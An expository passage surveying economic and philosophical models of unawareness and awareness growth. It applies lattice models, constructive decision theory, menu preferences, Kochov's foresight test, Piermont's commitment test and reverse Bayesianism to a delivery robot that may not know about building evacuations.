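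Holliday (2024) separates events from sentences in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*. On his account, an agent is aware of an event if it is aware of at least one sentence it understands that expresses the event. Awareness of "It is raining or it is not raining" is enough for awareness of the trivial event. The robot could then know the trivial event without having the thought about evacuations, which is a reason to doubt the plausibility axiom. Holliday rejects that axiom, and he proves that slightly weakening one of the axioms makes unawareness possible again. His model keeps one set of possibilities but lets some be vaguer than others. "The lift works" has two refinements, one with an evacuation and one without, and the robot can be aware of the vague possibility but not of the refinements.

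In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016), Fritz and Lederman go further and deny that the theorem establishes the claim in its paper's title. They distinguish three notions of awareness and concede that standard state spaces may be inadequate for one of them, but see no obstacle for the other two. In *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023), Rathke argues that any agent with real unawareness violates necessitation, so necessitation can't be used to refute the single state space. But he also replaces the usual knowledge operator, so he disagrees less with the proof than with the conclusion people draw from it. The theorem shows that a set of assumptions can't all hold together, and a defender of the single state space can choose which of them to drop.

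Dekel and colleagues would drop the assumption that every state makes every statement either true or false. In the states that an unaware robot has in mind, the statement "there is an evacuation" should be neither. In an appendix, they sketch a model that includes both states that settle every statement and states that don't, and they show that it satisfies versions of their three axioms. They leave open whether the model can support a useful theory of decision.

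### A lattice for the robot

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, turn this idea into a general model. They replace the single state space with a lattice of them, ordered by how much each can express. The robot needs only two. The poorer space mentions the lift, and the richer one also mentions evacuations. The payoffs are the ones from the original table, extended to cover an evacuation with the lift working or broken:

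| Space | State | Lift | Stairs | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer | Lift works | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Poorer | Lift broken | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Richer | Lift works, no evacuation | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Richer | Lift broken, no evacuation | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Richer | Lift works, evacuation | −50 | −20 | 0 |
| Richer | Lift broken, evacuation | −50 | −20 | 0 |

A projection maps each richer state to a poorer one by erasing what the poorer vocabulary can't express, so "lift works, evacuation" becomes "lift works". An event consists of some states in one space plus every richer state that projects onto them, so the event that the lift works contains three of the six states. The event of an evacuation contains the last two rows of the table, and its negation contains the two rows above them, so the poorer states belong to neither event.

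Suppose that the lift works, an evacuation is under way, and the robot hasn't yet reached the door. If the robot is unaware of evacuations, it considers possible only the two poorer states, "lift works" and "lift broken". It doesn't know that there is an evacuation, because that event contains only states from the richer space. Nor does it know that it doesn't know, because the event of its not knowing also contains only richer states. But if it sees that the doors are open and the lift is running, it can know that the lift works, which was impossible in the single-space model. A robot that is aware of evacuations considers richer states possible, and it can know that it doesn't know whether an evacuation is under way.

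The 1998 proof now fails at its last step. "There is an evacuation or there isn't" is true in every state of the richer space, but the unaware robot doesn't know it, because the states it considers possible lie outside that space. The robot still knows every tautology it can express. Heifetz and colleagues prove that their model satisfies all three axioms. They also prove that awareness in the model is symmetric, unlike the ozone scientist's, so an agent is aware of an event exactly when it is aware of the event's negation.

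The model also covers several agents with different vocabularies. In one example, the owner of a firm worth 100 is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a possible innovation, while a buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. The owner sees only reasons the firm might be worth less, and the buyer sees only reasons it might be worth more, so both may welcome a sale at 100. In standard models, common knowledge of rationality rules out such purely speculative trades. The same structure can describe a building manager who knows that the robot is unaware of evacuations.

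Heifetz and colleagues use Modica and Rustichini's definition of unawareness, under which an agent is unaware of something if he doesn't know it and doesn't know that he doesn't know it. Holliday has a good objection to this definition. His example is an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable when in fact it is committing fraud. He doesn't know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. The definition makes him unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he is thinking about it. Similarly, if a faulty sensor makes a robot sure that a broken lift works, the robot counts as unaware of the possibility that the lift works, even while it plans a route that uses it. In the model of Heifetz and colleagues, agents always consider the true state possible, at least as far as they can describe it, so the model rules out a kind of mistake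 that a deployed robot will make.

### What the unaware robot would choose

A lattice of what the robot knows doesn't yet say which route it takes. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, adds a theory of choice. An act is now a label with a consequence in every state of every space, as in the table above, and an agent whose awareness is limited to space $S$ values act $f$ at

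$$V_S(f) = \sum_{\omega \in S} \mu_S(\omega)\,u_S(f(\omega)).$$

In the poorer space, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the lift is worth 8 and the robot takes it. In the richer space, if an evacuation has probability 0.1 whether or not the lift works, the lift is worth 2.2, the stairs 3.4 and waiting 1.8, so the robot takes the stairs. The richer space also settles what belongs in the cell marked "lift works", because the robot's 10 and the analyst's −50 are now in different states. Unawareness now depends only on which space the agent's probabilities cover, not on a double lack of knowledge, so the robot with the faulty sensor counts as aware of the lift.

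Schipper's behavioural criterion, that an unaware agent treats both an event and its negation as null, follows from this model. His example has three contracts for buying a firm that might face a lawsuit. The first leaves the lawsuit with the buyer. The second leaves it with the seller, and the third does the same but pays the seller extra if there is no lawsuit. A buyer who is indifferent among all three can't be giving the lawsuit probability zero, because that buyer would object to the extra payment. For the robot, take three versions of the same trip by lift, one of them plain and the others with a deduction of 5 points under some condition:

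| Robot | Plain trip | Deduction if evacuation | Deduction if no evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of evacuations | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives them probability 0 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Gives them probability 0.05 | 5.1 | 4.85 | 0.35 |

The criterion distinguishes the first two robots, although both take the same route. It also shows that unawareness can lead to a loss even when nothing happens, because the unaware robot accepts the last version of the trip as readily as the plain one and then loses 5 points.

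The test assumes that a robot ignores a clause it can't interpret. Engineers might instead program it to refuse any task containing an unfamiliar term. The robot would then prefer the plain trip to the other two. Neither "evacuation" nor "no evacuation" would be null, so the criterion would classify the robot as aware of evacuations. A tester could expose the error by adding a clause with a nonsense word and seeing whether the robot refuses that task too, but this check isn't part of the criterion.

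In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper points out another obstacle to testing. A full test needs choices made at different levels of awareness, but a person who has become aware of something can't become unaware of it again. He therefore suggests reading the model as an analyst's beliefs about what the agent would choose. A machine is easier to test in this respect, because an engineer can restore it from a saved copy after each question.

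Schipper himself gives a reply that a defender of the single list could use. All six states can go on one list, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for the poorer states and zero for each richer state. The expected utilities then match those of the unaware robot for every act, including the three versions of the trip. Schipper calls this representation "impersonal" because the probabilities can't be the agent's own. Nobody can coherently say that they give an event probability zero because they are unaware of it. The list also assigns zero both to what the agent has ruled out and to what it has never considered. And only someone who already has the lattice can see that "no evacuation" is the negation of "evacuation", since the two together don't cover the list. These are good reasons to prefer the lattice as an account of what the robot believes, but the flattened list predicts its choices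 equally well.

### Programs instead of states

Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start with no state space. They observe that real options, such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", aren't described in terms of states. In their theory the agent chooses among programs, which it builds from a finite set of primitive choices and a finite set of tests, using "if … then … else". A test is a yes-or-no statement about the world. The robot's primitive choices are the lift, the stairs and waiting, and its one test is whether the lift works. One of its programs is "if the lift works, take the lift, else take the stairs".

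With one test and three primitive choices, the robot has $3^2 = 9$ programs that differ in what they do. The robot could run any of these programs, unlike most of the acts it had to rank under Fishburn's construction.

The main axiom, cancellation, concerns two lists of programs that lead to the same collection of primitive choices whatever the tests reveal. Compare these lists:

| List A | List B |
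|---|---|
| If the lift works, lift, else stairs | Lift |
| If the lift works, stairs, else lift | Stairs |

Whether the lift works or is broken, each list contains the lift once and the stairs once. Cancellation therefore requires that if the robot likes the first program in list A at least as much as the lift, it likes the stairs at least as much as the other program in list A. The original numbers satisfy this, since the first program has an expected utility of 9.2 and the lift 8, while the stairs have 6 and the other program 4.8. Blume and colleagues prove that if an agent's preferences are complete and satisfy cancellation, it behaves as if it had states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities and maximized expected utility. The states can be the possible combinations of test results, of which the robot has two.

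The theorem's representation sometimes has to include states that the agent can't describe. In one of their examples, the only outcomes allowed are \$0 and \$50,000, and an agent with no tests values 100 shares of Google strictly between them. With only one state, the shares would have to be worth exactly \$0 or exactly \$50,000. The representation therefore needs a state in which the shares turn out well and another in which they turn out badly, although the agent has no words for either. Similarly, if the only outcomes are 10 and −50, and the robot ranks riding a working lift strictly between them, the representation will include a state in which the ride goes badly.

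Blume and colleagues note that a second agent, who does have a test for whether Google is a good investment, could have the same representation. The derived states alone can't show whether the robot is aware of evacuations, but its language can, because only a robot with the right test can run "if there is an evacuation, wait". An engineer can look for that test in the planner's code without mentioning evacuations to the robot. This works for planners written by hand, but a neural network doesn't contain a readable list of its tests.

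Starting from descriptions also captures a kind of ignorance that the lattice misses, because the lattice can't treat two descriptions of one event differently. In an experiment that Blume and colleagues cite, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the results were presented as the number of patients who survived, 18 percent chose radiation. When the same results were presented as the number who died, 44 percent did. The theory can represent people who don't recognise that "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are equivalent. A robot might likewise have separate tests for "fire drill" and "building being cleared" and never connect them.

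The theory loses precision. Suppose the robot prefers a point to nothing, and would rather receive the point when the lift works than when it is broken. Its ranking of the four possible programs is then consistent with any probability above one half that the lift works, so an observer can't distinguish 0.51 from 0.8. Adding lotteries fixes the expected utility of each program, up to the choice of scale, but doesn't give unique probabilities.

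In *Constructive Decision Theory* the agent's language describes the conditions for acting but not the results. *Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) uses language to describe both. Its basic act is $do(\varphi)$, which means making the statement $\varphi$ true. This description is usually incomplete. "Raise the minimum wage to \$15" doesn't specify what happens to employment, and "get the parcel to the third floor" doesn't specify a route. The agent fills in the rest with a selection function, which picks, from the states where $\varphi$ is true, the one closest to the present state. The paper derives this function, along with probabilities and utilities, from the agent's preferences. If, in given circumstances, the agent is indifferent between "bring about X or Y" and "bring about X", then it treats X as at least as close as Y. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl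 and Halpern, 2023) proves a similar theorem for sequences of actions.

The robot and its designers could therefore agree on every probability and utility and still choose differently, because they fill in the instruction differently. The designers might take "get the parcel upstairs" to mean getting it there without blocking the staircase, while the robot's closest state is one in which the staircase is blocked. If the robot's language has no term for a blocked staircase, its states can't represent the difference.

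### Who supplies the missing word

The lattice can include evacuations in the analyst's space and leave them out of the robot's only because somebody thought of them. If the designers had missed them too, their lattice would have had no space richer than the robot's, and it would have represented the robot as aware of everything. A lattice can help an analyst who already knows about a hazard work out what a less informed system will do, but it can't help anyone discover the hazard.

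Designers could try to protect themselves by including many facts, but the lattice would still omit any fact they hadn't thought of, and it grows quickly. With $n$ independent facts and a space for every subset of them, there are $2^n$ spaces and $3^n$ states in total. Three facts give 8 spaces and 27 states, while twenty give about a million spaces and 3.5 billion states.

Programs have a similar limit because the set of tests is fixed, and Blume and colleagues leave the learning of new tests to future work. The robot can represent "if there is an evacuation, wait" only after someone has added a test for evacuations, and the theory has no rule for when a robot should ask for a new test.

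The robot in the two-level lattice also cannot suspect that anything is missing. In both states it considers possible, it is aware of every event those states can express, so its list seems complete to it. Schipper cites separate work that extends such models to awareness of unawareness. Without such an extension, the robot still has no reason to keep the option of waiting outside.

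## Which choices would reveal an agent that knows its list is incomplete

Two robots both allow for a broken lift. The informed robot also lists an evacuation, with probability 0.01 and payoffs of −50 in the lift, −20 on the stairs and 0 outside. The wary robot has no concept of an evacuation. It suspects only that something could make being outside better, and acts as if it had a third state with the same probability and payoffs. The same formula gives both robots' menu values, so each would give up as much as 0.2 to keep "wait" on the menu alongside the two routes, and they agree on the value of every other menu.

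The difference matters to an operator, who could correct the informed robot's estimate of 0.01 but would first have to teach the wary robot what an evacuation is. Epstein and colleagues report that Kreps conceded in 1992 that one cannot tell from choices between menus whether an agent foresees its subjective states or only behaves as if it did. In *A Model of Limited Foresight*, Kochov (2009) likewise notes that an observer who infers a nameless state from an agent's choices could equally conclude that the agent foresaw everything and that outsiders cannot verify the state.

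Ellsberg had found sensible choices that Savage's axioms exclude. In 2001, Dekel and colleagues asked for a similar counterexample to their own theory of menus, a concrete choice that is a sensible response to unforeseen contingencies but that their axioms rule out. The choice could violate an axiom they had stated or an assumption built into the set-up. They thought the most interesting assumption to relax was that the agent knows every action it could take.

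### A coin tossed late

Epstein, Marinacci and Seo argue against Independence, the axiom that mixing each of two menus with a third doesn't change how the agent ranks them. The usual defence of Independence assumes that an agent doesn't care whether a coin lands before or after it chooses from a menu. Epstein and colleagues argue that an agent aware of missing details might care, because it might behave as though a malevolent nature waits for it to act and then fills in the details in the worst way. If the coin lands before the agent chooses, nature can pick the worst details for that result. If the coin lands afterwards, nature has to fix the details first, and details that are bad for one result may be harmless for the other.

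Suppose the robot has a single contingency in mind, "something happens", which covers two details it cannot describe. Under one detail the lift pays 10 and the stairs 0, and under the other the lift pays 0 and the stairs 10. Either route could pay nothing, but a fair toss between them has an expected payoff of 5 under both details. The robot might therefore be indifferent between {lift} and {stairs} but strictly prefer {toss}. These preferences would violate Independence, because mixing each of {lift} and {stairs} equally with {stairs} gives {toss} and {stairs}, and Independence requires the robot to be indifferent between those too.

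Epstein and colleagues give two formulas for such an agent, which differ in what it expects to know when it picks from the menu. An agent may expect the missing details to be settled by then, even though it can't yet say what they are. It will know its own ranking of the options when the time comes, and for now it is unsure only how likely each ranking is. A menu $x$ is then worth

$$W^{MP}(x) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\int \max_{\beta \in x} u(\beta)\,d\pi(u),$$

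where $\Pi$ is a set of probability measures over future utility functions $u$. Alternatively, the agent may expect details to be still missing when it chooses. It will learn only that its true utility function lies in some set $U$, and it will judge each option by the worst case in that set:

$$W(x) = \int \max_{\beta \in x}\,\min_{u \in U} u(\beta)\,d\mu(U).$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of each set. The next table compares the formulas with ordinary expected utility at even odds. It assumes complete ignorance, so $\Pi$ contains every probability for the two details, and the robot that expects missing details is sure to learn nothing before it chooses.

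| Menu | Expected utility | Details settled ($W^{MP}$) | Details still missing ($W$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {lift} | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| {stairs} | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| {toss} | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| {lift, stairs} | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Every mixture of lift and stairs (the convex hull) | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If the robot expects the details to be settled, the menu {lift, stairs} is worth 10, because the robot will see which route is good and take it, and a coin flip would add nothing. If it expects them to still be missing, the same menu is worth 0, because it will have to pick a route that could be worth 0. Adding the mixtures then raises the menu's value to 5.

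The result for missing details is the more serious challenge to Dekel and colleagues. Only their additive representation requires full Independence, but all their representations require indifference to randomization. None of them fits a robot that strictly prefers to have a coin flip between the two options added to the menu {lift, stairs}.

The pattern also appears when the robot is only partly ignorant. Suppose the probability of the detail that favours the lift can lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. With settled details, each route is worth 3, the toss 5 and {lift, stairs} 10. The formula for missing details also gives 3, 3 and 5 if the robot has a 30 percent chance of learning that the lift is good, a 30 percent chance of learning that the stairs are good, and a 40 percent chance of learning nothing. But {lift, stairs} is now worth only 6, or 8 with all the mixtures. The difference of 2 is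 the 40 percent chance of learning nothing times the toss's value of 5, so how much the robot values having a coin at the door depends on how likely it thinks it is to arrive there without knowing which route is good.

Epstein and colleagues prove that $\mu$ is unique, while several sets $\Pi$ can fit the same choices. To get uniqueness, they have the agent rank lotteries over menus as well, which allows a direct test of whether the timing of a coin toss matters. Under complete ignorance, a coin that decides today whether the robot gets {lift} or {stairs} is worth 0, while {toss} is worth 5. Both models also need a fixed point of comparison, so the agent must be certain that one particular option will turn out worst. In the model with missing details, it must also be certain that another will turn out best. Epstein and colleagues call these assumptions "excess baggage", and they are demanding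 for a robot that doesn't know what might go wrong.

Whether the robot should want the coin is also debatable. Whichever way it lands, the robot takes the lift or the stairs and gets 10 or 0. If the detail that favours the lift has probability $p$, the lift is worth $10p$, the stairs $10(1-p)$ and the toss 5, so the toss is never worth more than the better route. The toss limits the harm anyone can do by learning which route the robot prefers. This would help against a thief who lies in wait on the robot's usual route, but choosing the lift does not make a fire in the lift shaft more likely.

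Even a sensible preference for the coin would not show that the robot's list is incomplete, because an agent with a complete list can also be unsure of probabilities. A second robot might have names for both details, say "fire by the lift" and "fire by the stairs", but not commit to a single probability for them. If it is as cautious as the robot that cannot name them, it will produce the same values. Epstein and colleagues treat coarse contingencies as one source of ambiguity. For example, an investor whose whole theory is that something will happen tomorrow can't rule out any probability distribution over returns.

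Dekel and colleagues encountered this problem in 1998. To express a stronger aversion to unforeseen contingencies, they suggested valuing a menu by its worst state, $\min_\theta \max_{b} U(b,\theta)$. They remarked that this formula closely resembled known models of ambiguity. $W^{MP}$ reduces to the same rule when $\Pi$ contains every probability distribution.

### Payments that cancel out

Kochov separates the two conditions by spreading payoffs over time. If all uncertainty ends in a single period, only an option that pays the same in every state has a certain result, and an agent's attitude to that option reveals nothing about which events the agent foresees. With several periods, an option's payoffs can arrive at different times in different states and still add up to the same total.

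In Kochov's example, a series of two-way shocks determines when a person receives money. The act $R$ pays \$10 in period 2 if the first shock goes one way and \$10 in period 3 if it goes the other. The act $L$ also pays a total of \$10 in every state, but its payments depend on later shocks. For simplicity, the person is risk-neutral and does not discount the future. If they foresee all the shocks and know the payments, they will value both acts at \$10, however uncertain they are about the probabilities. If they value $R$ at \$10 but $L$ at less, they have failed to see that $L$'s payments offset one another.

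Kochov turns this into a definition of foreseen events. An act is effectively certain if the streams of payments it yields in any two states are equally good. An effectively certain act is subjectively certain if the agent is indifferent between the act and the stream it yields in any given state, and if the same holds for every other effectively certain act that depends on the same events. The second condition is needed because indifference in a single case could be a coincidence. The foreseen events are the ones that the subjectively certain acts depend on.

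To apply this to the robots, suppose the lift is certain to work and the operator offers an insured trip. The trip pays 10 on an ordinary day. In an evacuation the robot loses 50, and the insurer credits it with 60 the next day. The informed robot values the trip at $10(1-p) + (-50+60)p = 10$ for any probability $p$ of an evacuation, so the value would be the same if the robot had a range of probabilities instead of one.

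An agent with limited foresight values an act $h$ in Kochov's model at

$$V(h) = \min_{p \in C}\int \sum_t \beta^t (\Phi h)_t\,dp,$$

where $C$ is a set of probability measures over the events it foresees, $\beta$ is a discount factor and $\Phi$ replaces payoffs that depend on unforeseen events with cautious estimates, one period at a time. In the simplest version, each estimate is the worst payoff for that period. The wary robot would then count −50 for today and 0 for tomorrow, and value the insured trip at −50.

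A milder version mixes the worst case with a fixed probability. Suppose the robot behaves as if an evacuation had probability 0.01 but gives the worst case a weight of 0.1. It then treats today's loss as having probability $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.109$ and tomorrow's credit as having probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. Without discounting, the trip is worth $3.46 + 0.54 = 4$, so the robot would choose a sure 5 instead. Neither a single probability of an evacuation nor a range of them explains this choice, because the loss and the credit depend on the same event.

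The test relies on Kochov's proof that an agent values every effectively certain act at its constant equivalent if it is consistent over time, has tastes that do not depend on the date or the state, and disregards what can no longer happen. According to the abstract of *A Definition of Unforeseen Contingencies* (Kochov, 2011), if an agent's utility is recursive, "all contingencies are necessarily foreseen". In the insured trip, for example, once the robot learns whether there is an evacuation, it faces either a gain of 10 or a loss of 50 followed by a credit of 60, and it values both at 10. If it is consistent, it must also have valued the trip at 10 beforehand. The theorem covers the standard recursive models of ambiguity, and it rules out a preference for early information as an explanation of the robot's discount.

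This meets the challenge if we count the structure of the menu model among its assumptions, because a menu has no sequence of payments that could cancel out. However, the wary robot's behaviour has other possible explanations. A robot might list evacuations and still undervalue the insured trip because its planner scores each day separately. It might also expect to be too badly damaged to use tomorrow's credit, a possibility Kochov excludes by assuming constant tastes. An act like $R$, which gives the robot 10 today if the lift works and 10 tomorrow if it doesn't, is a useful control for the first explanation. If the robot undervalues that act too, the fault probably lies in how it adds up payments.

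The test also misses a robot that does not suspect that its list is incomplete. Such a robot considers only the ordinary day and values the insured trip at 10, so it looks exactly like a robot that had foreseen evacuations. Kochov states this restriction in the 2018 article, where the agent is aware of its own unawareness and so unforeseen events are never null.

### Plans the agent writes for itself

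No one could offer the insured trip until someone had thought of evacuations. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, objects more generally that if the tester knows exactly what every option stands for, such a test can reveal nothing about an agent that is aware of more than the tester.

Piermont's test is whether an agent will commit to a plan in advance. In the leading example, Hal wants a new phone in six months, and his mother will buy it for him. If Hal is unsure only about prices and specifications, he can leave her instructions that cover every case. But if he suspects there may be phones he has never heard of, no instructions he can write are sure to get him the best one, so he would rather wait, even at some loss. Piermont proves that a fully aware agent is always willing to commit to some contingent plan, provided that every state has a best option.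 Under that condition, an agent that would rather accept a loss to delay than commit to any plan must be aware that it is unaware of something.

A plan written by an observer may leave out an event that the agent has in mind, so Piermont lets the agent write the plan itself. The agent reports its plan and the smallest payment $\delta$ for which it would commit to that plan. The tester then draws a random amount $d$. If $d$ is at least $\delta$, the agent receives $d$ and the tester carries out the plan. Otherwise the agent keeps its choice open. The agent's report affects whether it receives $d$ but not the size of $d$, so the agent does best by reporting $\delta$ truthfully.

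This separates the two robots that ranked every menu alike. The informed robot writes "wait if there is an evacuation, otherwise lift if it works and stairs if it doesn't". That plan is worth 9.108, as much as keeping all three options, so the robot reports $\delta = 0$. The wary robot can do no better than "lift if it works, stairs if it doesn't". If the lift also works in 80 percent of the cases it cannot describe, following this plan instead of choosing at the door costs it

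$$0.01 \times (0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 20) = 0.44,$$

so it reports $\delta = 0.44$. Menus could not bring out the difference because they contain no conditions, and the informed robot's only advantage is a condition that the wary robot cannot write.

Piermont's theorem is about missing options, such as calling a member of staff, and Dekel and colleagues had suggested looking at such options. Extending the theorem to a missing event seems reasonable if the plan may include any condition that the robot can express. The agent must also trust the tester to carry out the plan, and writing the plan must take little effort, because distrust or effort could make even a fully aware agent ask for payment.

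This test never mentions the missing item, but a question about possible gaps can still change what the agent believes. In Piermont's second story about Hal, his mother wants to hire him for the summer to write a program. Hal knows two programming languages and would accept a contract that specifies one of them for each of two possible circumstances. In one of those circumstances, a third language would suit both of them better. His mother doesn't mention it because hearing of it would make Hal realize how much else he may not know, and he might then expect more from a summer spent on his own projects and turn the job down. Similarly, telling the wary robot about evacuations could raise $\delta$, rather than lower it to 0 as a tester might expect, if the robot concludes that its list has other gaps.

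### Tests on a trained system

Ahn and Sarver (2013) acknowledge in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* that a person who meets an unforeseen contingency should learn from it, so their ranking of menus may change while the observer collects data. A tester can avoid this problem with a trained system by having some saved copies rank menus while others choose from them in a simulated building.

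Ahn and Sarver's theorem gives the tester two conditions to check. First, if adding "wait" makes a menu better, the robot must sometimes choose it. Second, if the robot sometimes chooses "wait", and not just to break a tie, adding it must have made the menu better. To rule out ties, the tester can vary the options slightly and see whether the robot still sometimes waits. A robot that meets the first condition but fails the second has completely overlooked some circumstance. Ahn and Sarver leave out agents that partly sense what they are missing, which are the agents the other tests are meant to detect.

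Here are the predictions for four robots, assuming that each would wait outside once it saw people pouring out of the building:

| Robot | Value of the insured trip | Payment needed to commit to a plan | Pays in advance to keep "wait"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists evacuations with one probability | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Lists evacuations with a range of probabilities | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Suspects that something is missing | Less than 10 | More than 0 | Yes |
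| Suspects nothing | 10 | 0 | No |

A robot could also pay for "wait" and never use it in any simulated trip. Ahn and Sarver interpret this case as a preference for freedom of choice. In a machine, it might be a habit that the engineers built in, or the simulation might leave out the circumstance in which the robot would use the option. A tester should therefore not dismiss the payment as waste.

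The tester has to test the part of the system that makes the decision. If the robot's language model writes the plan, it can include "wait if there is an evacuation" even when the route planner has no variable for evacuations. The robot will then require no payment and appear fully aware, although the planner would still take the lift. The opposite error is also possible. A neural network that reacts to crowds in the lobby but cannot describe what it is reacting to might refuse every written plan, even though its behaviour already covers the case.

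For a network like that, the tester could use the current weights as the plan, since they already determine what the network does for every input. The tester would then let the system choose between making the trip with the weights frozen and paying for the chance to update them first. If the system is willing to pay, that would suggest it expects to learn something its present policy cannot use. But this would be evidence that it suspects a gap in its list only if it would pay more than the amount it would give just to improve its estimates for the situations it already represents.

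All of these tests also require stable choices. Kochov assumes that the agent can rank any two actions and never ranks them in a cycle, and the other models make similar assumptions. If a language model's answer depends on the wording of the question or the order of the options, a gap of 0.44 between two reported values may be due to that alone. The tester should first ask the same question in many forms and measure how much the answers vary. The payments must also matter to the system. For the robot, they could be additions to an operating budget that its objective counts at face value. A language model that answers questions about imaginary money may only be repeating what people say about keeping their options open.

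## What each framework says once the unforeseen event has happened

The tests above all take place before anything goes wrong. Now suppose the robot reaches the lift with a parcel and finds people pouring out of the building. Neither of its two states allows for this. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a state $s$ after an observation $o$ as

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(o)}.$$

If the observation is impossible in both states, the formula divides zero by zero. It can't supply a third state either, because it needs a value of $P(s)$ for every state beforehand. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, point out that the universe only shrinks in Bayesian learning, because each observation eliminates states. They wanted a theory in which it can also grow.

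### Splitting old states and adding new ones

Karni and Vierø construct states from acts and consequences, so new acts split the old states and new consequences add new states. When a state splits, the probabilities of its parts must add up to its old probability. If the robot finds out that it can call a member of staff, the 0.8 for "lift works" might split into 0.6 for "lift works, call answered" and 0.2 for "lift works, call unanswered". The evacuation brings new consequences, so it needs its own state, whose probability must be taken from the existing states.

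Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, is that the old states give up probability in proportion to what they have. For any two old states $s$ and $t$,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(t)}.$$

If the robot gives the evacuation a probability of 0.05, its probability of a working lift falls from 0.8 to 0.76 and its probability of a broken one falls from 0.2 to 0.19. The odds are still four to one in favor of a working lift, and on an ordinary morning the robot would still take it.

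The rule follows from two axioms that connect the agent's preferences before and after the discovery. First, the agent ranks lotteries over familiar consequences as it did before. Second, if two acts have the same consequences in all the new states, the discovery doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. This second axiom applies Savage's sure-thing principle across a change in the list of states. Before the robot hears of evacuations, it is indifferent between a bet that pays 1 if the lift works and a bet that pays 4 if it is broken, since both are worth 0.8. If neither bet pays anything in an evacuation, the robot should still be indifferent afterwards. It is, because the new probabilities of 0.76 and 0.19 make both bets worth 0.76.

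The same rule covers null states, which the agent had in mind but considered impossible. In Karni and Vierø's example, doctors at the French hospitals in Panama stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the water and the fever but not that one could lead to the other. When someone discovers such a link, a null state becomes possible, and the probabilities of the other states fall by the same proportion. When someone discovers that a supposed link does not exist, the states that include it become null and the probabilities of the rest rise by the same proportion, which is ordinary Bayesian updating.

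The theorem does not determine the 0.05. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theorem doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either, and that an observer can infer both from the agent's choices. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that restricts the new probabilities further.

The robot in the lobby also has to know how informative the crowd is. Suppose a crowd like this appears in 90 percent of evacuations and on 1 percent of ordinary trips. With three states on the list, Bayes's rule applies again and raises the probability of an evacuation from 0.05 to about 0.83. The lift is then worth about −40, the stairs −15 and waiting 0.35, so the robot waits. This result depends mostly on the new state and the two figures about crowds, none of which reverse Bayesianism provides. The four-to-one odds matter more for the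 next day's trip.

### Discoveries that change the old odds

Even for the next day, odds of four to one may be wrong. Suppose evacuations often follow power cuts, which stop the lift, so that the lift is broken in four evacuations out of five. The robot must now decide whether its old 0.8 was the chance that the lift works on any day or the chance that it works on an ordinary day. Before the discovery, the robot had no way to distinguish the two.

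| What the old 0.8 referred to | Works, ordinary day | Broken, ordinary day | Works, evacuation | Broken, evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any day | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary days only | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

On the "any day" reading, the odds of a working lift on an ordinary day rise to almost five to one. On the other reading, they stay at four to one, but the overall chance of a working lift falls to 0.77. The robot can't preserve both ratios, and which one it preserves can affect its route. If evacuations have probability 0.07 instead of 0.05, the lift is worth 4.36 on the "any day" reading and 3.94 on the other, while the stairs are worth 4.18 on both.

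Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for the general version of reverse Bayesianism, which the philosopher Richard Bradley had endorsed. She argues that no plausible restriction of the principle gives the right results. In her view, what an agent should believe after a discovery depends on the dispositional attitudes it already had towards propositions it was unaware of. The source of the robot's 0.8 might reveal these attitudes. If the figure came from maintenance records covering every day of the year, including days with evacuations, the "any day" reading is the natural one, even though the robot had never heard of an evacuation.

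In reply, Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the process into two stages: the agent first revises its awareness, then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities. He thinks Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second, such as reverse Bayesianism. The table supports him, since both rows preserve four-to-one odds and differ only in what the old states are taken to correspond to.

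De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends orthodox Bayesianism instead. On her account, becoming aware of something always means becoming able to draw finer distinctions, so the agent only splits existing states and never adds new ones. This fits both the "any day" reading and Savage's own view that a small world neglects distinctions between states without leaving any states out. It is probably the best position for a defender of the fixed list, but the robot must still decide how much of the 0.8 to assign to evacuations.

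A discovery can also come with evidence. Suppose the robot first hears of evacuations from an engineer who has come to mend the lift. The engineer's presence suggests that the lift is broken, and a robot that kept its odds at four to one would ignore that evidence. In an abstract for a Stockholm University seminar, Steele and Stefánsson argue that preserving the old ratios is not appropriate in general, and they defend a more restricted principle. In a later abstract from Stockholm University, Stefánsson adds that rationality hardly constrains how beliefs respond to a discovery, but that it constrains surprisingly strictly how an agent can expect to respond to discoveries it anticipates. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) relaxes the original theory differently, by letting a new consequence rule out some of the old states.

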